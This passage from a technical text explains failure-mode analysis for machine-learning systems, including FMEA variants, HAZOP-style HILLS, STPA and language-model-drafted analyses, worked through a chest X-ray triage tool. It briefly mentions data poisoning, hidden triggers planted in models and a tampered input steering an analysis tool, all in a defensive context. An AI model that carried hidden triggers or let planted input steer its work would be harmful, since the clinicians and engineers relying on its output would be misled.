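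Finally, the team chooses an *action*, names someone to carry it out, and rates the row again afterwards. Suppose the hospital adopts the four-hour limit on waiting, which brings four out of five overlooked X-rays to a radiologist in time. Only 5% of the misses now escape notice, which lowers the detection rating to 8 and the product to 400. Severity stays at 10 because a patient whose X-ray is not caught in time can still die. The product has fallen by only a fifth, although four fifths of the danger has gone. The ratings are only ranks, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that multiplication is not defined for ranks, so the product is at best a rough guide to which row to look at first.

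### What can go wrong with an output

Engineers know from experience that a pump can leak, seize or crack. They have no comparable list of failure modes for a learned model, so the team starts with the ways the model's output can be wrong.

The FMEA handbook that American and German car makers share lists seven general failure modes for any function: it can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. Campean and colleagues applied this list to a system that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts a car's cruise control. Drivers of existing cars with this feature complain of missed signs and of harsh braking after the system detects too low a limit. The sign reader has two outputs, the speed limit and the distance to the sign. The limit can only take certain values, so an "excessive" or "degraded" limit is simply a wrong one. The distance is continuous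 and can be too large while the limit is correct. The researchers also added an eighth failure mode, an early answer, because different teams might otherwise classify it differently.

The same reasoning gives a short list for most applications that recognise things.

| Failure mode | Sign reader | X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed item | No limit reported at a sign | No flag on a collapsed lung |
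| False alarm | Limit reported where there is no sign | Flag on a healthy lung |
| Wrong class | 30 read as 80 | Fluid around the lung flagged as a collapsed lung |
| Wrong position | Right limit, placed 40 metres too far ahead | Wrong side marked, if the tool marks one |
| Late answer | Limit arrives after the car has passed the sign | Flag arrives after an hour |
| Wrong answer with high confidence | 80 reported for a 30 sign, at 99% | Collapsed lung given a 1% score |

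The last row is not in the car makers' list. Many models give a confidence score with each answer, which is another output with its own ways of being wrong. Errors in the score matter when a control depends on it. If the hospital sends every X-ray with a middling score to a radiographer, a collapsed lung that scores 1% will miss the second look that one scoring 45% would get. The stop-sign detector's warning matters for the same reason.

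#### Classification FMEA

In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published classification FMEA, a version of FMEA for models that sort things into classes. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in the models an automated car uses to perceive its surroundings.

Classifiers suit failure-mode analysis because their possible confusions can be listed. With $k$ classes, there are $k(k-1)$ ways to mistake one class for another. A car's detector that distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists, cars and empty background therefore has 12, including misses (a pedestrian taken for background) and false alarms (background taken for a pedestrian). An analyst can go through all 12 and work out what the car would do in each case. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may matter little if the car brakes for both, but taking a pedestrian for background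 may be fatal.

The danger of a confusion can also depend on where it happens. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car failing to detect another vehicle, which may be hazardous when the vehicle is close and harmless when it is far away. The safety argument counts only the hazardous cases. The paper groups single errors into *misperception patterns*, each of which identifies the drives that contain a certain kind of error. A pattern might be "no detection of a vehicle within 30 metres for at least one second". This is closer to a cause of collisions than "vehicle missed" is, because one bad frame in a video with thirty frames per second can easily pass without a collision.

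The list of 12 confusions covers every wrong answer, but someone still has to identify the circumstances in which a wrong answer becomes likely or dangerous, such as rain, distance or an unusual costume.

### Describing an error by its contribution to a hazard

Two difficulties remain. Analysts may not know why a model got a particular image wrong, which leaves the cause column empty or full of guesses. FMEA also starts from a failure to perform a function, so it can miss harm that an application contributes to while doing exactly what its makers asked.

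*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes a classification that avoids both. A *hazard contribution mode* is a way in which a model's output helps put the whole system in a dangerous state, whatever happened inside the model. The analyst asks whether the dangerous output was accurate, and whether it was of a kind the developers expected after validating the model. These two questions give four modes, which the researchers illustrate with examples involving cars and a drone.

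| | Accurate output | Output with an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A car measures its distance to a lane line correctly, but roadworkers have removed that line | Small sensor errors add up, and the car places the lane line farther away than it is |
| **Unexpected** | A drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by turning left, often a good manoeuvre, but the rules of the air require both to turn right | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

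An output error can be within specification and still be dangerous. Suppose the specification allows the car to misjudge its distance to the lane line by 15 centimetres, but the steering leaves a margin of only 10. An error of 12 centimetres then meets the specification but takes the car over the line. Smith and colleagues therefore separate the limit in the requirements from the safety threshold, which has to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle.

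Accurate but dangerous outputs occur in the X-ray example too. Some patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain. The tool correctly flags their X-rays, but this moves them ahead of patients who haven't been treated. If half of the 176 correct flags concerned patients with drains, 88 X-rays a year would move up the list for little benefit. The team would have no reason to enter this in its worksheet, because the tool performs its stated function, and no test of accuracy would reveal it. The remedy is to change the stated function to "flag untreated collapsed lungs".

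The line between expected and unexpected outputs is less clear, since it depends on what the developers knew. Smith and colleagues concede that the two hardly differ in their effect on the system, but distinguish them because the remedies differ. Developers can prevent much of the expected kind with better data and more thorough validation, but have to rely more on runtime monitors, backup systems and ways to disconnect the model for the unexpected kind. The scheme is also coarse, because an analyst who knows the four modes still has to think of specific failures such as the removed lane line. Smith and colleagues intend it as a guide to systematic thinking, for use alongside FMEA.

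### A worksheet for the X-ray tool

The table shows four rows that the hospital's team might write for the function of flagging collapsed lungs. The ratings appear in the order severity, occurrence, detection.

| Failure mode | Worst effect | Suspected cause | Existing control | Rating | Action | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, patient lying down | Death while the X-ray waits | Air spreads over the front of the lung; few such X-rays in training | Ward doctors watch for symptoms | 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 | Four-hour limit on waiting | 10 × 5 × 8 = 400 |
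| No flag, patient without a chest drain | Death while the X-ray waits | Model has learned to recognise drains | Ward doctors watch for symptoms | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | Test on X-rays without drains | Open until the test |
| Flag on a fold of skin | Another patient's misplaced feeding tube stays unread | The fold looks like the edge of a collapsed lung | None before the list changes | 10 × 9 × 10 = 900 | Radiographer checks flagged X-rays | 10 × 6 × 10 = 600 |
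| Ward doctor takes a missing flag as an all-clear | Patient goes home with a collapsed lung | Ward screens show the flags | Radiologist reads the X-ray later | 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 | Show flags only in the reading room | 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 |

Nobody knows whether the tool has learned to recognise drains, so the team enters the highest occurrence score until it has a figure. This row shows most clearly what the analysis adds to performance figures. The tool detects 176 of 200 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 88%, which would be the same whether it recognises diseased lungs or drains, as long as drains are as common in the test images as in the hospital's. Because the team suspects the problem, it can run a specific test and either confirm the problem or remove the row.

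Suppose skin folds account for 300 of the 476 false flags, or 3% of all X-rays. A radiographer who removes nine out of ten of these flags reduces them to 30 and lowers the occurrence rating from 9 to 6. But a fold and a collapsed lung look alike, so the radiographer will sometimes remove a correct flag. That is a new failure mode with a potentially fatal effect, and it needs its own row before the hospital adopts the check. One purpose of rating again is to find anything an action has made worse.

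The mistaken all-clear happens for one unflagged X-ray in a hundred, and it is dangerous only if the tool has also missed a collapsed lung. With 24 misses a year, both happen together about once in four years, which is in the lowest occurrence class. Removing the flags from the ward screens therefore can't lower the occurrence score, and the product stays at 100. Under the ALARP principle the hospital should still remove them, because the change costs almost nothing.

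False flags caused by skin folds score higher than missed collapsed lungs in patients lying down, even though missed collapsed lungs cause 0.5 serious harms a year in this hospital and false flags add only 0.2. This is because the analysis rates every row by its worst effect, as the standard procedure recommends, although a false flag usually delays another patient by only a few minutes.

### Failures in the development process

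In each row the team had to name a cause, and several of those causes come from how the developers built the model. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Pai (2019) commented on Microsoft's published list of machine-learning failure modes. Many entries described failures of the software, but others described failures in its development, which would be potential causes of the software failures. Separating the two kinds of failure gives two connected worksheets. For example, "few X-rays of patients lying down" is a cause in the worksheet for the tool's outputs and a failure mode in a worksheet for data collection.

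Factories have long used such worksheets, called process FMEA, for production processes. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* applied the idea to every step of developing a medical model, and warned readers not to copy its ratings, because the process it analysed was generic. ML FMEA, a more detailed version, was developed mainly by engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, presented by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues in April 2025, treats the development of a model as a production line with eleven steps. Developers decide what data to request, collect the data, bring them into one place, check them and prepare them. They train a model, tune its settings and analyse its performance. Then they install it in the product, validate it there and analyse feedback from use.

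A free template lists failure modes, causes and controls for each step, and the team adds its own ratings. The table shows the most informative entries and how they apply to the X-ray tool.

| Step | Failure | Suggested control | In the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | The request leaves out data that matter | Ask people who know the field | A radiologist would ask for patients lying down |
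| Collect data | Rare situations are missing | Sample widely, with unusual cases | Include X-rays from intensive care |
| Check data | Corrupt or odd records go unnoticed | Automatic checks for format, outliers and duplicates | Find X-rays stored twice |
| Train the model | The model fits its examples too closely | Cross-validation | Compare results on different parts of the data |
| Analyse the model | The team relies on a single measure | Several measures and a study of the errors | Look beyond "95% accurate" |
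| Install the model | The team cannot undo a bad update | A way back to the previous version | Keep the old model available |
| Validate the model | Test data derive from the development data | Collect an independent set | Keep each patient's X-rays in one set only |
| Analyse feedback | Performance declines unnoticed | Collect outcomes and watch for changes in the data | Record which collapsed lungs the tool missed |

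The order of the steps matters because later controls cannot always catch earlier failures. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into, say, five parts and train five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. A model that has memorised its examples does badly on the part left out. But if half of the collapsed lungs in the whole collection come with a chest drain, about half of those in each part will too, and a model that recognises drains rather than collapsed lungs passes all five tests. The team has to deal with that failure in the data request, where it arises.

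Some of the suggested controls fit their failures poorly. For the choice of an unsuitable algorithm, the 2025 paper recommends automatic tuning, which adjusts the settings of an algorithm that the developers have already chosen. In an online presentation two months later, recorded in Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Schmitt suggested a better control, which was to train two or three candidate models in the same way and compare them. The paper also pairs delays in bringing data together with checks on data quality, which do not shorten the delay. A team that uses the template as a checklist should therefore check whether each control would prevent or reveal the failure listed beside it.

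At the same event, Schmitt explained the method's central idea, which is that developers with a good process will have a good model. This is a reasonable inference in a factory, where engineers know from experience which machine settings produce sound parts. Developers know less about which steps produce a good learned model. They could follow all eleven steps with care and still produce a tool that misses 40% of collapsed lungs in patients lying down, perhaps because the images do not contain enough information. A completed ML FMEA therefore supports the ALARP claim, but not the claim that the error rate meets its target. Schmitt and colleagues describe the method as one part of a larger safety case, and said in 2025 that they had yet to demonstrate its benefits on a worked example.

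### The 2026 revision of ML FMEA

A year later, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reported on applications of the method to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and changed it in three ways.

The revised method begins with a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. The original template had a column for effects on the larger system, but no step for identifying them. Without that step, a data engineer asked to rate the severity of a missing batch of X-rays can only guess. With a list of hazards, the engineer can see that one of them is an X-ray of a collapsed lung going unread while nobody suspects the condition, and that a missing batch from intensive care makes this more likely.

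They also added a step for constructing the ground truth, meaning the answers that developers treat as correct, or the reward signals that guide a model learning by trial and error. Errors in this step are unusually hard to find by testing. Suppose radiologists labeled the X-ray tool's training and test images from the X-rays alone. If a collapsed lung is too small for them to see, they label the image "healthy", whichever set it is in. When the tool also misses it, the test counts the answer as correct, and the measured sensitivity comes out too high. The test score gives no reason to doubt the labels, but an analyst who asks how they could be wrong will think of checking a sample against CT scans, the reference that Nakamura and colleagues used.

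The third change is a set of severity, occurrence and detection criteria designed for machine learning, because users had found the traditional criteria ambiguous. For example, if 2% of the labels in a training set are wrong, "occurrence" could mean the 2%, the chance that a labelling project produces that many errors, or the share of wrong outputs that result. These can differ widely. If 200 wrong labels are scattered at random over 10,000 images, they may do little damage, but they could make the model perform badly on patients lying down if they were all on images of those patients.

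The revision also maps the worksheets onto the requirements of several safety standards for road vehicles and AI. The mapping helps a company show an assessor that it has done the required analyses, but it doesn't add to what the analyses prove.

### Guide words at three levels

The chemical industry developed another way to search for failures, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Analysts divide a plant into *nodes*, such as a pipe or a tank, and combine guide words with properties of the process at each node. "No" with "flow" suggests a blocked pipe, and "more" with "pressure" suggests a burst one. For each deviation from the intended operation, the team looks for hazards, causes and remedies. FMEA users often borrow guide words to think of failure modes, and ML FMEA's template also includes them.

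*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to systems that contain learned models. The method, HILLS, has three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the model and the inside of the model. The paper applies it to an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock.

At the system level, one node is the flow of data from the camera to the detector. The deviation "no action" leads to the hazard of an erratic path, because currents push the robot about when it does nothing. One possible cause is a brief loss of camera data, and one remedy is to add acoustic guidance. At the life-cycle level, the analysts apply the guide word "wrong" to the node "labelling". People mislabel some images, which lowers accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a *latent hazard*, because a wrong label harms nobody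 until it affects the robot's movements. The remedy is to check the labels. Inside the model, the analysts divide the network into functional blocks. "Imprecise" extraction of image features may come from having too few layers, and the suggested remedy is a deeper network.

In the X-ray tool, one node is the transfer of an image from the X-ray machine to the tool. The guide words give some obvious failures here, such as "no image" and "late image". They also give "part of an image", which could mean an X-ray that cuts off the top of the lung, where escaped air collects when a patient is standing. None of the four worksheet rows covers this failure, and the remedy is a simple check on the framing of the image.

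HILLS starts with the hazards of the whole system, which ML FMEA has done only since 2026. HILLS also gives more attention to attackers. For the guide word "perturbed", analysts consider whether someone could secretly alter training data or plant a hidden trigger in the model, whereas the 2025 version of ML FMEA discusses security mainly as the protection of sensitive data. However, ML FMEA has ratings for ranking its rows and more ready-made entries.

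The innermost level of HILLS is its least convincing part. Engineers can seldom confirm that an output was wrong because the network had too few layers, and adding layers may improve or worsen its performance. Smith and colleagues avoid such diagnoses by looking only at the output's effect. Qi and colleagues allow a team to stop before the innermost level if it has already dealt with every hazard at the outer levels, which will often be sensible.

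Linking the levels is even harder. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" during development might explain "no action" in the water. A shared word is only a hint, and they acknowledge that experts may describe the same problem with different words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each cause changes the probability of its effects, but its probabilities are illustrative. They call using such a network in practice "an open challenge". For the X-ray tool, the links would be the most useful part, because they would show how much a given improvement in the training data reduces the number of X-rays of collapsed lungs that go unread.

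### Applications built on language models

A language model produces free text, so analysts cannot count its possible errors as they can count a classifier's confusions, but they can still use guide words. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write the list of medicines in a patient's discharge letter. "Part of" suggests a list with a medicine missing, "other than" suggests a wrong medicine or dose, and "as well as" suggests a medicine the patient has never taken. The last error is an example of *hallucination*, in which a model makes up plausible information.

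Safety analysts have begun to work on data-driven applications. Schmitt and colleagues mention a 2024 conference paper in which Murphy applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a chatbot. STPA focuses more on unsafe commands and feedback between the parts of a system, including its users, than on the failure of any one part.

A hospital can also work backwards from incidents. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a scheme for reviewing clinical AI failures, named after the meetings at which doctors discuss cases that went badly. Reviewers record a trigger, a mechanism, a clinical pathway and a corrective action. For the discharge letter, the trigger might be a gap in the patient's record, and the mechanism might be that the model fills the gap with a fabricated dose. The clinical pathway might be that a family doctor prescribes that dose, and the corrective action might be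 to require a link from every medicine to its source in the record.

These entries correspond closely to the columns of an FMEA worksheet, so a hospital could copy each reviewed case into a worksheet and look for the same mechanism elsewhere. The scheme's categories are provisional, and institutions can add new failure modes as they find them. But a review starts from an incident, and a newly deployed application has none, so the team has to anticipate failures such as a made-up dose before they reach a patient.

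## How complete and repeatable failure-mode analysis is

The rows in the hospital's worksheet depend on who took part in the analysis. If a second team would write different rows, or rate the same rows very differently, an assessor should trust the first team's list less. Researchers have tested this mainly on hospital routines, because two teams can analyse the same routine and staff record what later goes wrong.

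### Two teams, one process

In 2009, two teams from one English hospital trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the work into similar steps, and each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' ratings also differed so much that they would have tackled different problems first.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared these worksheets with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common type in the records. Neither team had thought of missed doses, although applying the guide word "no" to the step of giving the drug would have identified them.

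The teams' ratings didn't match the incident reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams gave most of these failures a severity of 5 to 7, but the reports recorded no harm or minor harm. The gap is partly because the teams rated what could happen, while the reports describe what did, and staff don't report every incident. Even so, a team can't use its occurrence ratings in place of measured frequencies.

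Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe a similar test at a British cancer centre, where seven staff analysed radiotherapy for lung cancer. Each person first scored a draft list of 34 failure modes alone. For half of the failure modes, their scores differed by more than 5 points on at least one of the three scales. They agreed on single scores at a two-hour meeting, so the finished worksheet does not show the disagreement. Of 38 incidents over two years, 13 matched nothing on the list. Nine of those were delays or appointment problems, which people focused on radiation doses may not regard as failures.

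Raters can also disagree for good reasons. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, another radiotherapy study, often linked differences in ratings to how the two institutions worked. A failure may really be more frequent at one institution than at the other. Ratings can also vary by profession. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and therapists gave significantly different risk priority numbers to 12% of the failure modes. A hospital that borrows another hospital's worksheet for the X-ray tool should therefore have its own doctors and nurses rate every row again.

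### Why the risk priority number misleads

In the cancer centre's worksheet, treating the wrong patient scored 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to a risk priority number of 40. Positioning a patient up to 5 millimetres off for one session ranked higher, with 4 × 9 × 7 = 252, although its severity was only 4. When Gilmore and Rowbottom sorted the list by severity first, treating the wrong patient rose into the top four, and coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which had led the list with 400, dropped out of the top ten.

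Multiplying ranks weights harms against each other in ratios that nobody chose. For example, a death rated 10 counts as exactly two and a half times as bad as a harm rated 4, such as having to repeat an X-ray. Multiplying also distorts differences in frequency. Each step on the X-ray team's occurrence scale roughly doubles the frequency, but the product doubles only from 1 to 2 and rises by just a ninth from 9 to 10.

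Small disagreements between raters can also reorder the list. A failure rated 3 for severity and 8 on the other two scales scores 192, and so does one rated 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the others. As Shebl and colleagues point out, one more point of severity adds 64 to the first score but 24 to the second. They also note that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings yield only 120 different products, and that 24 combinations give 72, although the risks behind them may be quite different. Averaging the raters' scores doesn't help, because averages of such ranks have no valid basis either, according to the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy with particle beams.

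### Action-priority tables

The American car industry's standards body, AIAG (2008), suggested that teams not use the risk priority number as their main measure of risk. AIAG and VDA (2019) replaced it in their joint handbook with a table that assigns each of the 1,000 rating combinations a high, medium or low *action priority*, giving the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. As Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains, a team must act on a high priority or improve the controls, and should do so for a medium one. SAE International (2021) added the method to its FMEA standard.

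Quality Digest (2020) illustrates the change with two factory failures that both score 240, the product of their ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. The first is rated 10, 8 and 3, so inspectors catch nearly all of the bad parts, but one that escapes can kill a customer. The second is rated 3, 8 and 10, so many bad parts reach customers but only annoy them slightly. The older rules already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score. The new table builds that priority into the ranking.

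It still depends on the ratings, and therefore on who gives them. It also does little to rank the X-ray tool's four worksheet rows, which all have a severity of 10. Nobody can add two "highs" and a "medium" and compare the total with a limit of one serious harm per 10,000 X-rays. A failure that nobody wrote down gets no priority under either system.

### Harm when every part works

A team filling in an FMEA worksheet considers one failure at a time. The 36 failure modes on the cancer centre's final list form 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three, far too many to discuss. *Fault tree analysis* deals with combinations by starting from a hazard and working back to the sets of events that would together produce it. It is a useful supplement, but somebody still has to think of the hazard and the events.

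Parts that each work correctly can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the X-ray tool flags an image within two minutes and the reading-list software sorts the list whenever a radiologist opens it, as their specifications require. If a radiologist opens the list at nine and reads from the top until lunch, a flag that arrives at ten past nine won't change the list on the screen for hours.

STPA, the method that Murphy applied to a chatbot, is meant to find such cases. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson began developing it in 2004. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow in any of these cases:

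- nobody gives the command;
- somebody gives it when it is unsafe;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they look for the reasons and write a safety requirement. For the command "move this X-ray to the front", the case "too late" leads them to ask when the list is sorted again. They might then require an open list to update within a minute of a new flag. An FMEA team could find the same problem if it treated the whole path from flag to screen as one function, but the standard procedure gives it less reason to do so.

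#### Comparisons with FMEA

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* tested three methods with 21 students in three groups. The groups analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time. For each method, the researchers calculated the share it produced of all the safety requirements found with any of the three.

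| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the largest share of the requirements but took longer. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and each average comes from only three sessions. The shares also overstate how complete all three methods are, because the total leaves out requirements that every group missed.

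Experienced analysts found less difference between the methods. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both to a system that brakes a car before a collision. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication between parts. Neither method found a hazard involving human error, perhaps because the system needs little input from the driver.

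The two methods therefore shared 13 of 30 distinct hazards, or 43%. The hospital teams, using the same method on the same process, shared 17 of 83 failures, or 20%. The two studies counted different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of analysts may matter as much as the choice of method. A comparison with one analysis per method cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts.

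#### Machine-learning systems

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system. They analysed how the training data was prepared, how the image model was combined with content filters, and how an artist used the finished product. Across these three stages, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA 47 unsafe commands.

Both methods revealed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words that particular social groups use. The model could then work poorly for artists from those groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams, which an analyst who looks only at the model would miss. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might send its filtering rules too late for the product team to build them in.

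The same lead author carried out both analyses at every stage, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. Rismani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that such analyses are hard to validate because most of the predicted failures have not happened. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that STPA's steps carried over easily to three AI case studies, and offers a guide for applying them. This is evidence that people can use STPA on such systems, but not that STPA finds most of their hazards.

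In interviews for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), machine learning practitioners could readily name failure modes but were unsure whether they could list them all. They noted that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. STPA does, but some feared that its diagrams would oversimplify social effects. They also found it hard to divide a large model into functions, as FMEA first requires, or to draw it as a set of controllers, as STPA first requires.

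### Analyses drafted by language models

Many analyses never get done. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed 8 analyses. Seven of the others fell through because the participants had no time. A language model can draft a long list of failure modes in minutes, so several groups have tested whether the drafts are any good.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four large language models to suggest failure modes for software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already analysed this software, and one of their lists contained 290 failure modes. Staff who knew the software well prompted the models and collected 190 suggestions. They rejected 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful, another 67 were duplicates, and the remaining 79 were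 new. The three the experts rated riskiest all concerned unclear responsibility, such as staff skipping a quality check because they assume that the software or a colleague has done it.

The team removed every failure mode that the earlier analyses already contained, so this result does not show how much the models missed. There was also no new human team for comparison. A new team might have found many new failures too, since the second team in the antibiotics study added 33 to the first team's 50. The models rated risk poorly, with an average risk priority number of 110 against the experts' 36, though part of the gap may come from the team's decision to keep the higher score when duplicates had different scores.

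*From Documents to Database* (2025) tested how completely a small model could list the parts where failures could occur, using guides to 12 types of industrial equipment. With the whole guide, the model found 84% of the parts in the experts' analyses, and 99% of the parts it listed matched theirs. However, picking out parts that a document describes is easier than predicting how they will fail. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on STPA tasks, but it measured accuracy against analyses that people had already made, which cannot reveal a hazard that both the model and the people overlooked.

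Models also make things up. Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, built an assistant on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and examined seven of its answers closely. All seven contained invented or overly specific details, usually in references or accounts of incidents. For example, when asked how to prevent staff from failing to report a patient's pacemaker, the assistant sensibly suggested checklists and alerts in the patient's record, but cited the wrong sections of a safety guideline. The 51 professionals surveyed still gave the assistant a median of 4 out of 5 for effectiveness. Newer models may invent less, but users who find the advice plausible have little reason to check the references.

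*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found a related fault when it compared engineering documents written by models and by experts. The models gave estimates without any basis and specified too much too early. In an FMEA worksheet, an invented occurrence rating looks the same as a measured one. The drafting tool can also have its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and identified several, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

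For now, the best-supported use of a language model is to suggest additional rows for people to check. The team should write its own list first, because a team that starts from a fluent draft may stop looking for what the draft leaves out.

### Estimating what is missing

Two separate lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The second hospital team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its own 50 failures were also about 34% of the total, which gives

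$$\hat{N} = \frac{50 \times 50}{17} \approx 147.$$

Together the teams listed 83 different failures, so about 64 would be on neither list. Missed doses were certainly among them. The estimate is too low if some failures are obvious to everyone and others to hardly anyone, and too high if the teams described the same failure in different words or worked in hospitals with different routines. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing failures are. But a small overlap between the lists is a clear sign that the search is unfinished, and a team working alone can't see that sign because it has no second list to compare with its own.

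Suppose the X-ray worksheet has no row for patients with pacemakers. The team may have considered pacemakers and had good reason to think they do not confuse the tool, or nobody may have thought of them. If the team recorded the possibilities it rejected and why, an assessor could tell which happened. Even then, the worksheet can show only which failures the team looked for and what it did about them, so it cannot support a claim that no other serious failure modes exist.

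Testing on a random sample of the hospital's X-rays does not depend on the list in this way. If pacemakers make the tool miss collapsed lungs, those misses will turn up in the sample about as often as they do on the wards, even if nobody suspected pacemakers.

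## From a failure mode to a performance target

A worksheet row such as "no flag on a collapsed lung" describes an error and its worst effect. Developers also need a performance target, which is the highest rate of that error at which the risk is still tolerable. Engineers derive it by working backwards from the harm and estimating at each step how often one event leads to the next.

### A target for the X-ray tool

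Suppose five hospitals like the one in the example use the tool. Together they take 50,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 1,000 show a collapsed lung. A limit of one serious harm per 10,000 X-rays allows five serious harms a year. The hospitals assign one of the five to collapsed lungs that the tool misses, two to delays that false flags cause for patients with other urgent findings, and two to failures that nobody has listed. The last share is a guess, but setting it to zero would mean assuming that the worksheet lists every failure.

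About 2% of patients whose collapsed lung the tool misses come to serious harm, because ward doctors overlook a quarter of them and the delay seriously harms one in twelve of those. If $N$ is the yearly number of collapsed lungs, $m$ the miss rate, $h$ the share of missed patients who come to serious harm, and $L$ the limit, then

$$N\,m\,h \le L, \quad\text{so}\quad m \le \frac{L}{N\,h} = \frac{1}{1000 \times 0.02} = 0.05.$$

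The tool may miss at most 50 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs, so its sensitivity must be at least 95%. At its current sensitivity of 88%, it would miss 120, and about 2.4 patients a year would suffer serious harm.

The hospitals could close this gap without a better model. With the four-hour limit on waiting, which catches four out of five overlooked X-rays in time, only 0.4% of missed patients come to serious harm. The hospitals can then tolerate 250 misses, so a sensitivity of 75% is enough. The target for the software therefore depends on a hospital rule that no test of the software covers.

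Some products on the market would meet the stricter target, at least on their makers' test images. In July 2026 FDA cleared CXRDetectAI, which had found 97.4% of the collapsed lungs in its test. FDA judged it substantially equivalent to an older product with a sensitivity of 88.9%, a comparison that doesn't require a limit on harm. In the five hospitals, without the four-hour rule, a tool with the older product's sensitivity would miss about 111 collapsed lungs a year and exceed the limit twofold.

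### What the 95% assumes

The calculation is short, but it contains several assumptions, and changing any one of them moves the target.

| Assumption | Alternative | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 collapsed lungs a year | 2,000, with the same limit | 97.5% |
| Ward doctors notice three missed cases in four | They notice only half, because they have come to rely on the flags | 97.5% |
| No patient with a flagged collapsed lung comes to harm by waiting | One in 2,000 does | 97.4% |
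| The tool misses treated and untreated patients equally often | It misses only untreated patients | 97.5% |
| All harm to missed patients counts against the limit | Only harm beyond that under the old reading order counts | 90% |

The last row depends on what happened to these patients before the tool. Radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival, and delays seriously harmed 10 of the 1,000 patients a year, or 1%. With the tool, delays seriously harm 2% of missed patients, because radiologists read flagged X-rays first. The calculation uses the full 2% because residual risk includes harm that the tool fails to prevent. Half of that harm would have happened without the tool, and hospitals that counted only the other half could accept 100 misses. The old reading order is the right comparison for deciding whether the tool is worth having. At 95% sensitivity, the number of these patients seriously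 harmed falls from 10 a year to 1.

The 2% also depends on how busy the radiologists are. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, express the average wait of patients who have the condition as

$$W = \text{Se}\cdot W_{+} + (1-\text{Se})\cdot W_{-},$$

where Se is the sensitivity and $W_{+}$ and $W_{-}$ are the average waits for flagged and unflagged images. In one of their examples, a tool with 95% sensitivity saved these patients about two minutes on average in a quiet department and about an hour in a busy one. As in the Hamburg simulation, the average can fall while the missed patients, who appear only in the second term, wait longer.

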